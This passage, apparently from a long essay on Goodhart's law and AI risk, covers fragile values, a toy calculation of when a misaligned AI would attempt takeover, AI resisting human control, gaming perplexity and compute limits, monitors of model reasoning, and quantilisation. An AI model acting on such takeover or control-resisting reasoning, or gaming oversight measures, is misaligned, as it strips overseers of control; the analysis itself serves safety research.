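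Experiments are a better guide to what happens by default than reasoning about tails, and their results are mixed. The eventual fall in Gao and colleagues' gold scores supports Maier and colleagues, though Kwa and colleagues' measurements suggest that heavy tails may not be the cause. Gao and colleagues' formula also held far beyond the range they had fitted it to, so researchers can sometimes find a breaking point in advance, at least when they have a good substitute for the goal. They do not have one for an AI that affects the whole of society.

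The case for caution does not depend on harm being the "plausible default". Suppose that training a system further would probably bring some benefit but might cause an irreversible loss a thousand times as large. Stopping is the better choice if the chance of the loss is above about 0.1 per cent. But that decision depends on estimates of a small probability and an enormous loss, and people are especially bad at making such estimates.

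Maier and colleagues argue that the danger grows when systems act as agents. Staying switched on, gathering resources and becoming more capable help with almost any goal, so training would tend to favour behaviour that secures them and resists human control. They acknowledge that some critics dispute whether this is inevitable. They recommend limiting optimisation, either by ending training early or by restricting the size of the model, but do not say where to set the limit. Nobody can be sure that a given limit comes before the breaking point unless that point can be found. A lower limit is more likely to be safe but gives up more of the benefits.

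Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, similarly argue that greater planning ability amplifies any small ambiguity in an instruction. An AI told to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases might find that the surest method was to eliminate all life. They expect such failures to become more likely and more severe as capability increases, and they openly invoke the precautionary principle because nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. They also write as though optimising an approximation must eventually damage the goal. This is too general, because the count of large asteroids stayed reliable throughout NASA's search. As an alternative, they propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own, and would keep track of its uncertainty about the world and about what people intend. People would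 still have to decide what to do with its predictions, and could still choose a bad target.

### Slightly different values

The belief that an AI's goal must be almost exactly right goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that human value is fragile, meaning that losing a single part of it could make the future worthless. If a powerful AI shared every human value except the dislike of boredom, people might spend eternity repeating one perfect experience. If the missing value were concern for consciousness, the AI might build a flourishing civilisation in which nobody felt anything.

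In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a general argument behind these examples, and the closest he finds is extremal Goodhart. Two sets of values may agree across all the familiar options, but extreme optimisation searches a far larger range, where that agreement may break down completely. The best possible world by one standard would then be no better than a random one by the other, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little to anybody. Carlsmith does not regard this as a proof, because it leaves unexplained when and why the agreement breaks down.

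The argument also applies to people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition or with happiness in a simulation, which on Yudkowsky's account would destroy nearly everything of value. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who says that moral systems agree about everyday cases such as theft and charity but differ wildly when taken to extremes. Utilitarianism might fill the universe with drugged rats, and a religious morality might have everyone singing hymns inside giant jewelled cubes. Utilitarians can disagree just as sharply with each other, since one who wants as much happiness as possible would fill the universe with it, while one who only wants to prevent suffering might prefer it empty.

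If tiny differences in values were enough to cause catastrophe, nobody could trust anyone else with great power. People could not even trust their future selves, since reading a book might change their values slightly. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. If he is right, small differences between people matter less than the argument implies, and the same may be true of some differences between people and AI systems. But his view is a judgement about what people would do with unlimited power, which nobody has ever observed.

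People might come to agree if they thought for long enough. This would leave fewer differences for optimisation to magnify, though value would be just as fragile. Carlsmith calls such agreement a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. Even if people never quite agreed, their ideal worlds might still be good by one another's standards.

Some values seem to escape the problem because they are easily satisfied. Suppose an AI gives 1 per cent of its concern to human welfare and 99 per cent to a project of its own. If the value of each rises in proportion to the resources spent on it, the AI does best by giving humans nothing. If the value of each rises only with the logarithm of the resources, the AI does best by giving humans 1 per cent. One per cent of 10²² star systems is 10²⁰, which should be plenty for most human purposes. A small amount of concern could therefore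 be enough, provided the AI had a reasonably accurate idea of what was good for people.

Values that focus on avoiding harm are less fragile in another way. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering has little to fear from a universe full of paperclips or rocks, because neither can suffer. But an AI with the same values might treat an empty universe as ideal, which would make it dangerous to people who want a flourishing future.

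It is also unclear how extreme the optimisation has to be. Paperclips are a misleading example because they have almost nothing to do with what people want, so even weak optimisation for them would produce very little of human value. When a goal is closer to what people want, the difference matters only under stronger optimisation. For example, someone who wants the highest total happiness and someone who wants the highest average will agree about which hospital treatment to fund, as long as it does not change the size of the population. They will disagree when somebody can create trillions of people whose lives are barely worth living. An AI with a slightly mistaken idea of honesty or helpfulness may likewise behave well across an enormous range of tasks. Researchers have looked for ways to keep powerful systems within such a range by making them optimise less strongly. If they succeed,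 fragile values would be much less dangerous.

### A world of many powers

A balance of power among several AI systems would not ensure a good future. If one AI wants paperclips, another staples and a third thumb-tacks, they might divide the universe peacefully and leave nothing in it that people care about. They might also strike bargains so thorough that they act like a single optimiser, though there is little evidence about whether real agents would. Still, many people find a future with several powerful AI systems less alarming than one with a single ruler, and Carlsmith has some sympathy with this. He observes that people already live together without sharing the same values, partly because laws, incentives and rival powers keep any one of them from taking over. On this view, AI is as much a problem about the balance of power as about values.

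A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that this reasoning would also count against population growth, since every newborn child will have slightly different values from everyone else and a larger population reduces each person's share of power. Yet few people think they would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion. The reader also doubted that adding tens of billions of AI systems with roughly human abilities would make people worse off, unless those systems were warlike or formed a natural coalition against humans.

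The comparison holds as long as the newcomers need the people already there. Strangers make one another richer by trading, and laws protect the weak. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to become so much more powerful than humans that people would have nothing to offer them and no means of defence. Carlsmith agrees that people are likely to fare badly if those with nearly all the power are completely indifferent to them. The number of powers matters less than whether some of them care about people, or whether people keep enough strength of their own to protect what they value. That is a much lower standard than requiring a single ruler to have exactly the right goal.

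Fragile values could also make conflict more likely. Suppose an AI assigns a value of 1 to taking over the world, 0 to trying and failing, and *v* to leaving humans in charge. By its own standards, trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than *v*. If values are fragile, the AI might see a future run by humans as nearly worthless, with *v* at, say, 0.01, and a 2 per cent chance of success would then be enough. If *v* were 0.9, it would need a chance of more than 90 per cent. But if success were certain, even an AI that valued a human future at 0.99 would gain from taking over, unless it objected to seizing power.

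The same calculation applies to rival governments that each expect to lose everything if the other gains control. Either side can lower the other's temptation by promising it a share of the future, which raises *v*. This works only if the other side believes the promise, and it is unclear how humans and AI systems could make binding promises to each other.

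## A single number as a limit on AI development

AI companies face a similar problem. Each would find it easier to slow down if it could check that its rivals were slowing down too, and for that they need a quantity they can all measure. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, argued in public about what that quantity should be.

OpenAI opened the exchange on 22 November with *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. To keep AI under human control, the essay proposed that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity is a proxy for a model's general ability, which is only a rough guide to how hard the model would be to control.

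### What perplexity measures

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers adjust the model to predict a vast collection of text as well as possible. They then test it on text it has never seen and record the probability it gave to each actual next token. The model's log-perplexity, also called its pretraining loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Lower scores mean better predictions. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 50 and 25 per cent, its log-perplexity over the two would be (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04.

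Pachocki reported scores on OpenAI's internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's researchers gave their models open mathematics problems for more than a year before one, with a score of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the right token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, a probability of about 50 per cent, but does not know what they will be.

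This makes it hard to decide where to set a limit. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki says much the same. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that performance on particular tasks followed predictably from pretraining loss in only 39 per cent of cases. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date.

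The essay lists four weaknesses of its own measure. Companies use different training and test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It does not measure progress made after pretraining, especially chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model works through a problem in writing before answering. And nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because all text is partly unpredictable.

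The significance of a given fall depends on the floor, which is unknown. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. If the floor were 0.30, the two falls would remove about 12 and 17 per cent. Officials who set limits at equal intervals could therefore be allowing much larger jumps in ability near the bottom of the scale. This is a potential extremal failure, since officials would be relying on the number in a range where nobody has tested it.

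On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea in a joint statement. They gave perplexity the leading role, calling it "our closest approximation of model IQ", but recommended using it alongside other evaluations. OpenAI also proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and said that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. For the first limit, those safeguards should concern monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing.

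### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main problem is that loss does not reflect much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant, and this hardly changes the pretraining loss. Kaplan compared the losses OpenAI had published with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, both give the figures.

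| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A safety limit needs an upper bound because it is meant to ensure that no permitted model is too capable.

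This gap is an omission, like the attributes missing from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy. It existed before anyone proposed a limit, so it is not a Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. The gap is large enough to hide an acceleration in progress from anyone watching only OpenAI's loss. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew nearly twice as fast from April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

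Kaplan's next objection is that companies could easily game the number. According to another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a company could avoid a limit with almost no drawback by changing how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. This would be an unusual adversarial failure, because the company would want a worse score.

Engineers could make a model's log-perplexity worse without changing which words it picks. Suppose a model has to choose between two possible next words and picks the right one nine times in ten. If it gives its choice a probability of 90 per cent each time, its log-perplexity is 0.33. If engineers make it less confident, so that it gives the same choice only 70 per cent, its log-perplexity rises to 0.44. An inspector with access to the model could detect this trick by readjusting its confidence, but someone who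 received only the final score could not.

A model's confidence can also make perplexity misleading when nobody is trying to game the measure. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. In the two-word example, a model that is right 92 per cent of the time but always assigns 99 per cent probability to its choice has a log-perplexity of 0.38, which is worse than the 0.33 of the less accurate but better calibrated model.

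The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning. A company that could not lower its pretraining loss further would put its money and staff into reinforcement learning instead, even if it did not intend to evade the rules. This is closest to a causal failure. Loss has been a useful guide to ability partly because companies were free to improve both stages, and limiting one of them would change how capable a model with a given loss is.

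### A limit is not a quantity to maximise

Most of the Goodhart failures described so far happen because someone wants a number to go up. UBS bought assets that looked safe by its own measure, and chatbot developers trained for a higher proxy score. Pachocki's proposal might seem to avoid the problem altogether, because nobody would gain by getting closer to the limit.

But the companies are still maximising capability. A model's capability can be written as *C = P + D*, where *P* is the part that loss reflects and *D* is everything it leaves out. A developer trying to maximise *P* might increase or reduce *D* by accident. But if a developer wants the highest possible *C* and must keep *P* at or below some value *c*, then once *P* reaches *c* it can improve its model only by raising *D*, so all its effort goes into the part that the regulator cannot see. This pressure doesn't exist below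 the limit, so even if a number has tracked capability well for years without being regulated, that is little evidence of how well it would work as a binding limit.

Kaplan's figures give some idea of how much models could still improve under a limit on loss. The score rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss, but by only 10 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, whose loss was much lower. In that period, the kind of improvement that a limit would have allowed raised the score more than twice as much as the kind it would have prevented.

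Pachocki could reply that the two routes are not independent. On his account, pretraining creates latent abilities, and reinforcement learning and other techniques draw them out. If so, a given *P* allows only so much *D*, and a company held at one level of loss would eventually run out of abilities to draw out. The mathematical results that appeared at 0.76 are some evidence for this, since OpenAI had been posing such problems to earlier models for over a year. Mowshowitz doubts that this evidence is strong, because almost everything about the models was improving at the same time. Even if later training can add only so much, the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 suggests that the limit may be far above the starting point.

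A limit that redirects effort can still slow the growth of AI capability. Suppose that capability would otherwise grow by 20 points a year, half from pretraining and half from reinforcement learning. If a limit stopped all gains from pretraining, and the freed staff and computers raised the gains from reinforcement learning to 14 points, growth would fall by 30 per cent. With these figures, the limit would make people less safe only if a point gained through reinforcement learning were more than two and a half times as dangerous as a point gained through pretraining.

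Nobody has measured that ratio, and the evidence conflicts. Anthropic's models practise on simulated tasks in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments. 凤凰网科技 reports the company as saying that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. IT之家 gives automated misalignment scores for four recent Claude models, which fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. This suggests that a rule favouring small models with heavy reinforcement learning could be a mistake. However, Kaplan warns that the models' greater awareness of being tested complicates the scores. He also accepts that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which is the loss of monitorability that worries OpenAI.

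### Limits on computing power

Lawmakers have already tried a simpler number, the amount of computation used to train a model. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI systems, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. These thresholds determine which developers have extra duties, but they do not forbid anyone to train a larger model.

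Better algorithms let a developer build the same model with less computation, so increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. On the same day as Kaplan's essay, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that McCandlish thinks relying on this threshold alone could miss quite capable models, and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵.

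A lower threshold would also become less effective over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress. Researchers look for more efficient methods anyway, so this would happen even if nobody tried to game the threshold. But a threshold gives them another reason to look, and also makes it attractive to stop just below the limit.

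The disclosure worried people who hope to enforce an international agreement by monitoring large computing centres. The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum discussion, called it bad news for most such proposals. One plan would publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could watch every computing centre big enough to exploit them. If dangerous models need less computation, smaller centres that nobody is watching could train them. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones. He guessed that Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that newer methods would reduce this by about two-thirds, to around 10²⁶. If those figures are right, monitoring could still work for some time, though not for as long as its designers had hoped.

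A limit on perplexity, unlike one on computation, does not become looser as pretraining methods improve, because an algorithm that makes better predictions with the same computation also lowers a model's perplexity. For this reason, Tenobrus, who works at the evaluation organisation METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thought perplexity a better basis for a limit than computation alone, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure. However, computation is easier for outsiders to check. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but to know a model's perplexity they need the model itself or a report from the company that built it.

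### The case for a crude shared number

Ordinary tests of ability, one alternative to perplexity, stop being useful once models do well on them. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions on which GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93 per cent. A score at that level shows that a model is at least as good as the test requires, but not how much better it is. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing their models partly by citing upper bounds on the risk, and that tests able to provide those bounds are becoming scarce.

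Loss keeps changing long after a test like MMLU has stopped distinguishing between models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Capability scores also become available only later, whereas developers can watch loss during pretraining and stop when it reaches an agreed value, before they have a finished model with unknown abilities.

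A common number may also help before anyone agrees on a limit. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, without knowing whether other companies were applying comparable standards. A company that does this may be slowing its own work while others continue. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed perplexity as a natural measure to track and called on other companies to publish theirs. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, and Anthropic released its curve within two weeks of Pachocki's essay, even though Kaplan disagreed with using perplexity to set a limit.

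Companies have much less reason to game a number published only for information than a binding limit, so they could learn a good deal from one another before gaming became worthwhile. This is the best argument for starting with a crude measure, but it is a weaker argument for making that measure binding. A limit that everyone trusts but that misses half of what matters could create the same false confidence as BP's injury rate.

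### Which design answers which failure

Kaplan would track three things besides loss: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability score addresses the omission and makes it pointless to switch to reinforcement learning to get round the limit. Lorica likewise thinks AI's share of the work on new models, and progress in monitoring them, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

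The rule for combining the measures matters as much as the choice of measures. Suppose the companies set limits of 0.89 on loss and 140 on the capability score. If crossing either limit means stopping, only GPT-4o may go ahead, because o1 and o3 cross the score limit and GPT-4.5 crosses the loss limit. If a company has to stop only when its model crosses both, all four models may go ahead, and a company can avoid stopping by keeping just one measure within its limit. The stricter rule prevents this, but it will sometimes stop a harmless model.

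Comparisons between companies require a common unit. Models divide text into tokens in different ways, and using fewer, longer tokens raises the average loss per token. If the total loss on a passage is 200, it averages 0.8 over 250 tokens and 1.0 over 200 tokens, although the predictions are equally good overall. Microsoft could compare its score with OpenAI's because it used the same tokens and the same test. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies instead report bits per byte, which would give them a common unit by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, though they could still game the score.

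Private test data can reduce gaming, because a company that does not know which texts an examiner will use cannot train its model to do badly on those texts in particular. Drawing a new and larger sample for each test would also reduce random error, which matters because a company could otherwise test a model repeatedly and report the most convenient result. If the typical error were 0.005, the highest of ten independent readings would be about 0.008 too high on average, enough to put a model whose true score was 0.695 on the permitted side of a limit at 0.70. Secret texts do not prevent the trick involving confidence, however, because it works on any text. To prevent it, inspectors need access to the model, and Kaplan proposes placing independent auditors inside the companies.

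Regulators could deal with drift by setting dates for revising a limit. A threshold on computation could fall every year unless regulators decided otherwise, so that delay would not weaken the rule. Limits on loss would instead need revision because each new range of scores may bring unexpected abilities. Regulators could set only the next limit, as Pachocki suggests, and leave later ones until they had seen what models could do. However, frequent revision gives companies that find a limit inconvenient regular opportunities to argue for a looser one.

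Pachocki's proposal contains a target as well as a limit. Developers could go beyond the first limit after reaching a milestone, such as finding a successor to the present method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Because reaching that milestone would allow a company to train a more powerful model, the company would have a strong reason to produce a monitor that passes the milestone's test, whether or not it would catch a model that was trying to hide something. The test therefore needs more protection than the perplexity score. Outsiders should write it, keep its cases secret and include models they have deliberately trained to deceive.

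## Settling for good enough

Companies that accept a limit on one measure of AI still want as much capability as they can get within it. Optimisation pressure also falls if decision-makers want less than the maximum. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called this satisficing in the 1950s. A satisficer sets an aspiration level, a standard that counts as good enough, and chooses an option that meets it.

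People now use "satisficing" to mean a rule for ending a search, a standard for choosing between policies already proposed, or a restraint on a machine that would otherwise optimise too hard. The reasons for one use don't automatically support another. An official may stop searching because time is short, but that is no reason to restrain a machine that can examine a million options in a second.

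### When to stop searching

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe Simon's satisficer as someone who looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets the standard. Some learning algorithms use the same principle. The one in *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) tries different actions until one exceeds its aspiration level, then uses what it has found.

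Stopping early reduces optimisation pressure, but it also sacrifices some true value. In the earlier bell-curve example, the true values of bids have a variance of 4 and the panel's errors a variance of 1. An official who reads bids until one scores at least one standard deviation above average will read about six, and the chosen bid will have an average true value of 2.7. An official who reads a hundred bids and takes the highest scorer will get 4.5. Stopping early therefore reduces the average gap between the chosen bid's score and its true value from 1.1 to 0.7, but lowers the average true value by 1.8.

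Reading bids takes time, though. If the time spent assessing each one is worth 0.15 units of value, the first official's rule is the best possible policy, and reading all hundred loses far more value than it gains. A commenter on *In praise of maximizing with some caveats* points out that a maximiser can include the effort of searching in the objective. On this view, Simon's rule is ordinary optimisation with that effort counted. This seems right when the official knows how much bids vary and how much effort it takes to read them. Simon's rule is more useful to someone who knows neither, but they may set the standard badly. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that exploration never settles if the standard is too high. For example, a ministry that would fund only a plan to end all risk of extinction would keep reading bids and never choose one.

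### Robust Decision Making

Policy analysts have a different reason for satisficing, which applies even when they know all their options. They often face deep uncertainty, where there are no agreed probabilities or agreed model of the consequences. Around 2000, Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for such cases called Robust Decision Making. Analysts simulate a very large number of possible futures and look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them, rather than the best policy under a single forecast.

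Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the method with a study by Robalino and Lempert, who asked when governments should add subsidies for energy-saving technology to a carbon tax. The analysis goes through these steps:

1. Build a model. Theirs simulated a varied population whose decisions about energy affected the economy and, through it, everyone's later decisions.
2. List the policies to compare, which were a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two.
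3. Give each uncertain quantity a plausible range. The level of carbon dioxide before industrialisation is well known, but the effect of energy costs on economic growth is not.
4. Choose a manageable set of futures. A search algorithm picked 1,611 combinations of values to represent the full range. The analysts then varied the five quantities that mattered most to the decision and held the others at their averages.
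5. Score each policy in each future by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best available policy for that future.
6. Identify the conditions under which each policy does well or badly.
7. Search the full range for futures that would overturn the conclusion, and if there are any, revise the policies or the ranges and start again.

Robalino and Lempert found that the combination could work better than a tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the technology became cheaper to produce at scale or people learned about it by adopting it. They also compared the policies under different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that breaks the classical assumptions, and found the combination preferable when both probabilities were moderate or high.

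The final search for counterexamples protects against extremal failure by making analysts look for the conditions in which their favourite policy breaks down. But all the futures come from one model, so a flaw in it affects them all. UBS also tested its holdings against bad scenarios, but its staff left out the harshest. No model of a danger such as hostile AI is nearly as well grounded as those of the energy market.

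No one knows whether the method improves decisions over the long run. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that it is too new to have long-term results, and that existing studies examine how people use the tools and what they think of them. They conclude that the case for the method's decision rule must rest mainly on whether the rule is reasonable in itself.

### Passing in most futures

*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends robust satisficing, which means asking what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances. Suppose a ministry has two policies and four possible futures, and scores each policy on how well civilisation is doing a century from now.

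| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Average | Futures scoring at least 60 | Futures scoring at least 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 200 | 90 | 30 | 10 | 82.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Policy B | 70 | 65 | 62 | 40 | 59.25 | 3 | 0 |

If the four futures are equally likely, A has the higher expected value. With a standard of 60, however, a robust satisficer chooses B, because B meets the standard in three futures and A in only two. With a standard of 80, the satisficer chooses A, because A still meets the standard in two futures and B now meets it in none. The switch happens within a few points, with B ahead at 62, the policies level at 64, and A ahead at 66.

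The result therefore depends on whether the standard marks a real difference. If civilisation can recover from any setback that leaves it at 60 or above, but not from anything worse, B's extra pass is worth a great deal. If 60 is just a round number, choosing B gives up A's score of 200 for very little. Counting passes also ignores how badly a policy fails. In the fourth future both policies fail, but A scores 10 and B scores 40.

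Mogensen and Thorstad think robustness is intuitively appealing because people distrust best guesses. The philosopher John Broome advises governments facing climate change to adopt the most reasonable probabilities they can and maximise expected value. But a policy that is best under those probabilities may be terrible under others that the evidence does not rule out. If the last two futures have a 40 per cent chance each and the first two only 10 per cent each, policy A's average falls to 45 and policy B's only to 54. An official who could not tell which set of probabilities was right might reasonably prefer B.

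Other rules for such cases put too much weight on a few opinions. Suppose the members of a panel assign different probabilities, and the evidence supports each assignment equally well. One rule permits any policy that at least one member considers best, which could permit nearly everything. Another permits only policies that every member considers best, which could rule out everything. A third ranks each policy by the lowest expected value any member gives it, and so ignores everyone else. Robust satisficing judges a policy by how many members find it acceptable. As Mogensen and Thorstad formulate it, the value of policy *o* is *μ*(*S*ₒ), where *S*ₒ is the set of probability assignments on which its expected value meets the standard and *μ* measures the size of that set. Analysts more often apply the rule directly to futures, as in the table.

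### Probabilities by the back door

Counting the futures in which each policy passes may assume that all the futures are equally likely, even though it seems to avoid using probabilities. If every future counts once, the policy that passes in the most futures is also the one most likely to pass under that assumption.

In the table this makes no difference. With a standard of 60, B passes in every future where A does and in one more, so B is at least as likely to pass whatever the probabilities. But a policy C that scored 20, 30, 75 and 70 would pass in the third and fourth futures, while B passes in the first three. B wins the count by three to two, but it is more likely to pass than C only if the first two futures together are more probable than the fourth. The count also depends on how the analysts divide up the possibilities. If they split the fourth future into three, according to where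 a pandemic starts, C passes in four of the six futures and B in three, though the analysts have learned nothing new about the world.

Using panel members' probabilities in place of futures raises the same problem, now about how likely each member is to be right. Suppose one member puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 5 per cent, and an official thinks each equally likely to be right. The official is then committed to a single probability of 3 per cent, which deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out.

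One answer, from Mogensen and Thorstad, is that perhaps no member of the panel is right, because the evidence supports only a vague opinion that the whole panel represents together. The share of the panel that approves of a policy would then not be the probability of anything. They are not sure that this will persuade people. The analysts often call the probabilities "unknown", which implies that there is a correct one to find. The answer also fails when the rule counts futures, since exactly one of those will happen.

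Officials can start by checking whether one policy is good enough in every future where its rival is. If so, they can use robust satisficing to choose it without relying on hidden probabilities. Otherwise, they are weighing some futures against others, even if they don't admit it, and would do better to state the weights.

### Why a standard and not a ranking

Another way to seek robustness is to choose the policy that is best in the largest number of cases. The operations researcher Martin Starr proposed a rule of this kind in the 1960s, and Lempert has cited it as an inspiration. Mogensen and Thorstad defend satisficing against it by comparing both approaches with voting systems.

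Starr's rule resembles an election in which each voter names one favourite. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone, so the combination wins. If the ballot instead lists two versions of the combination with slightly different subsidies, its supporters may split 30 to 30, and the tax wins although nobody has changed their mind about it. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable. Supporters of the combination can approve both versions, so adding the second version doesn't make them lose. This matters for policy because analysts can divide almost any proposal into as many versions as they like.

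The defence works only if the standard stays fixed when the list of options changes. Robust Decision Making normally defines "good enough" as low regret, which depends on the other options. If a regret of up to 35 is acceptable, A passes in all four futures in the table, with regrets of 0, 0, 32 and 30, while B fails in the first and passes in the other three. Adding a policy D that scores 0, 0, 70 and 50 raises the best available score in the last two futures. A's regrets there rise to 40, so A now passes in only two futures. B still passes in three and replaces A as the winner, although D itself passes in only two. With a fixed standard of 60, B wins with or without D.

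Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend an absolute standard, which they also think suits catastrophic risk better. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if no policy could have prevented it, yet every policy would then have a regret of zero. Lempert and colleagues prefer regret because decision-makers don't want to look foolish in hindsight. Ministers do have to worry about that, but it is a poor reason to let the presence of a hopeless option determine the choice between two serious ones.

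Approval voting is better than naming a single favourite, but it may not be the best system. Other voting methods use no standard of acceptability, and Mogensen and Thorstad see this as the biggest obstacle to their defence of satisficing. A critic might also object that satisficing lets officials choose a policy that is worse than another in every future, as long as both meet the standard equally often. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that meeting the standard in many futures need only be a necessary condition for choosing a policy, so officials can still reject any policy that is worse than another in every future.

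### Choosing at random from the top

A sensible standard isn't enough to restrain a powerful AI system, because the system may meet it by extraordinary means. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise form of restraint, quantilisation, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between imitating a human and maximising expected utility.

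A quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions that people trust on the whole, such as the actions a human expert might take, weighted by how likely the expert is to take them. It ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps only the top fraction *q*, and picks at random from those. If *q* is 1, it imitates the expert, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that only considers actions the expert might take.

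Discarding the rest makes each remaining action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. If the trusted actions cause an average harm of *h*, the quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most *h*/*q*, whatever the harm consists of. Choosing from the top 10 per cent multiplies the average harm by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1 per cent by at most 100. The worst case occurs when all the harmful actions are among the highest-scoring.

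For example, suppose the ministry receives 500 bids, and one would create a dangerous pathogen, though nobody knows it. Funding a bid at random carries a 1 in 500 chance of disaster. Funding one at random from the top tenth carries a chance of at most 1 in 50. Funding the highest-scoring bid could make disaster certain, if the flaw that hides the danger also raises the score. Officials can limit the risk by choosing at random from the top tenth without knowing which bid is dangerous or why, but they need to believe that dangerous bids are rare overall.

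Adding a bonus for resembling the trusted actions does not give the same protection. The forum post *When to use quantilization* explains that a system maximising a mixture of reward and resemblance still tends to settle on one action, and that action could have hidden harms.

### What the guarantee needs

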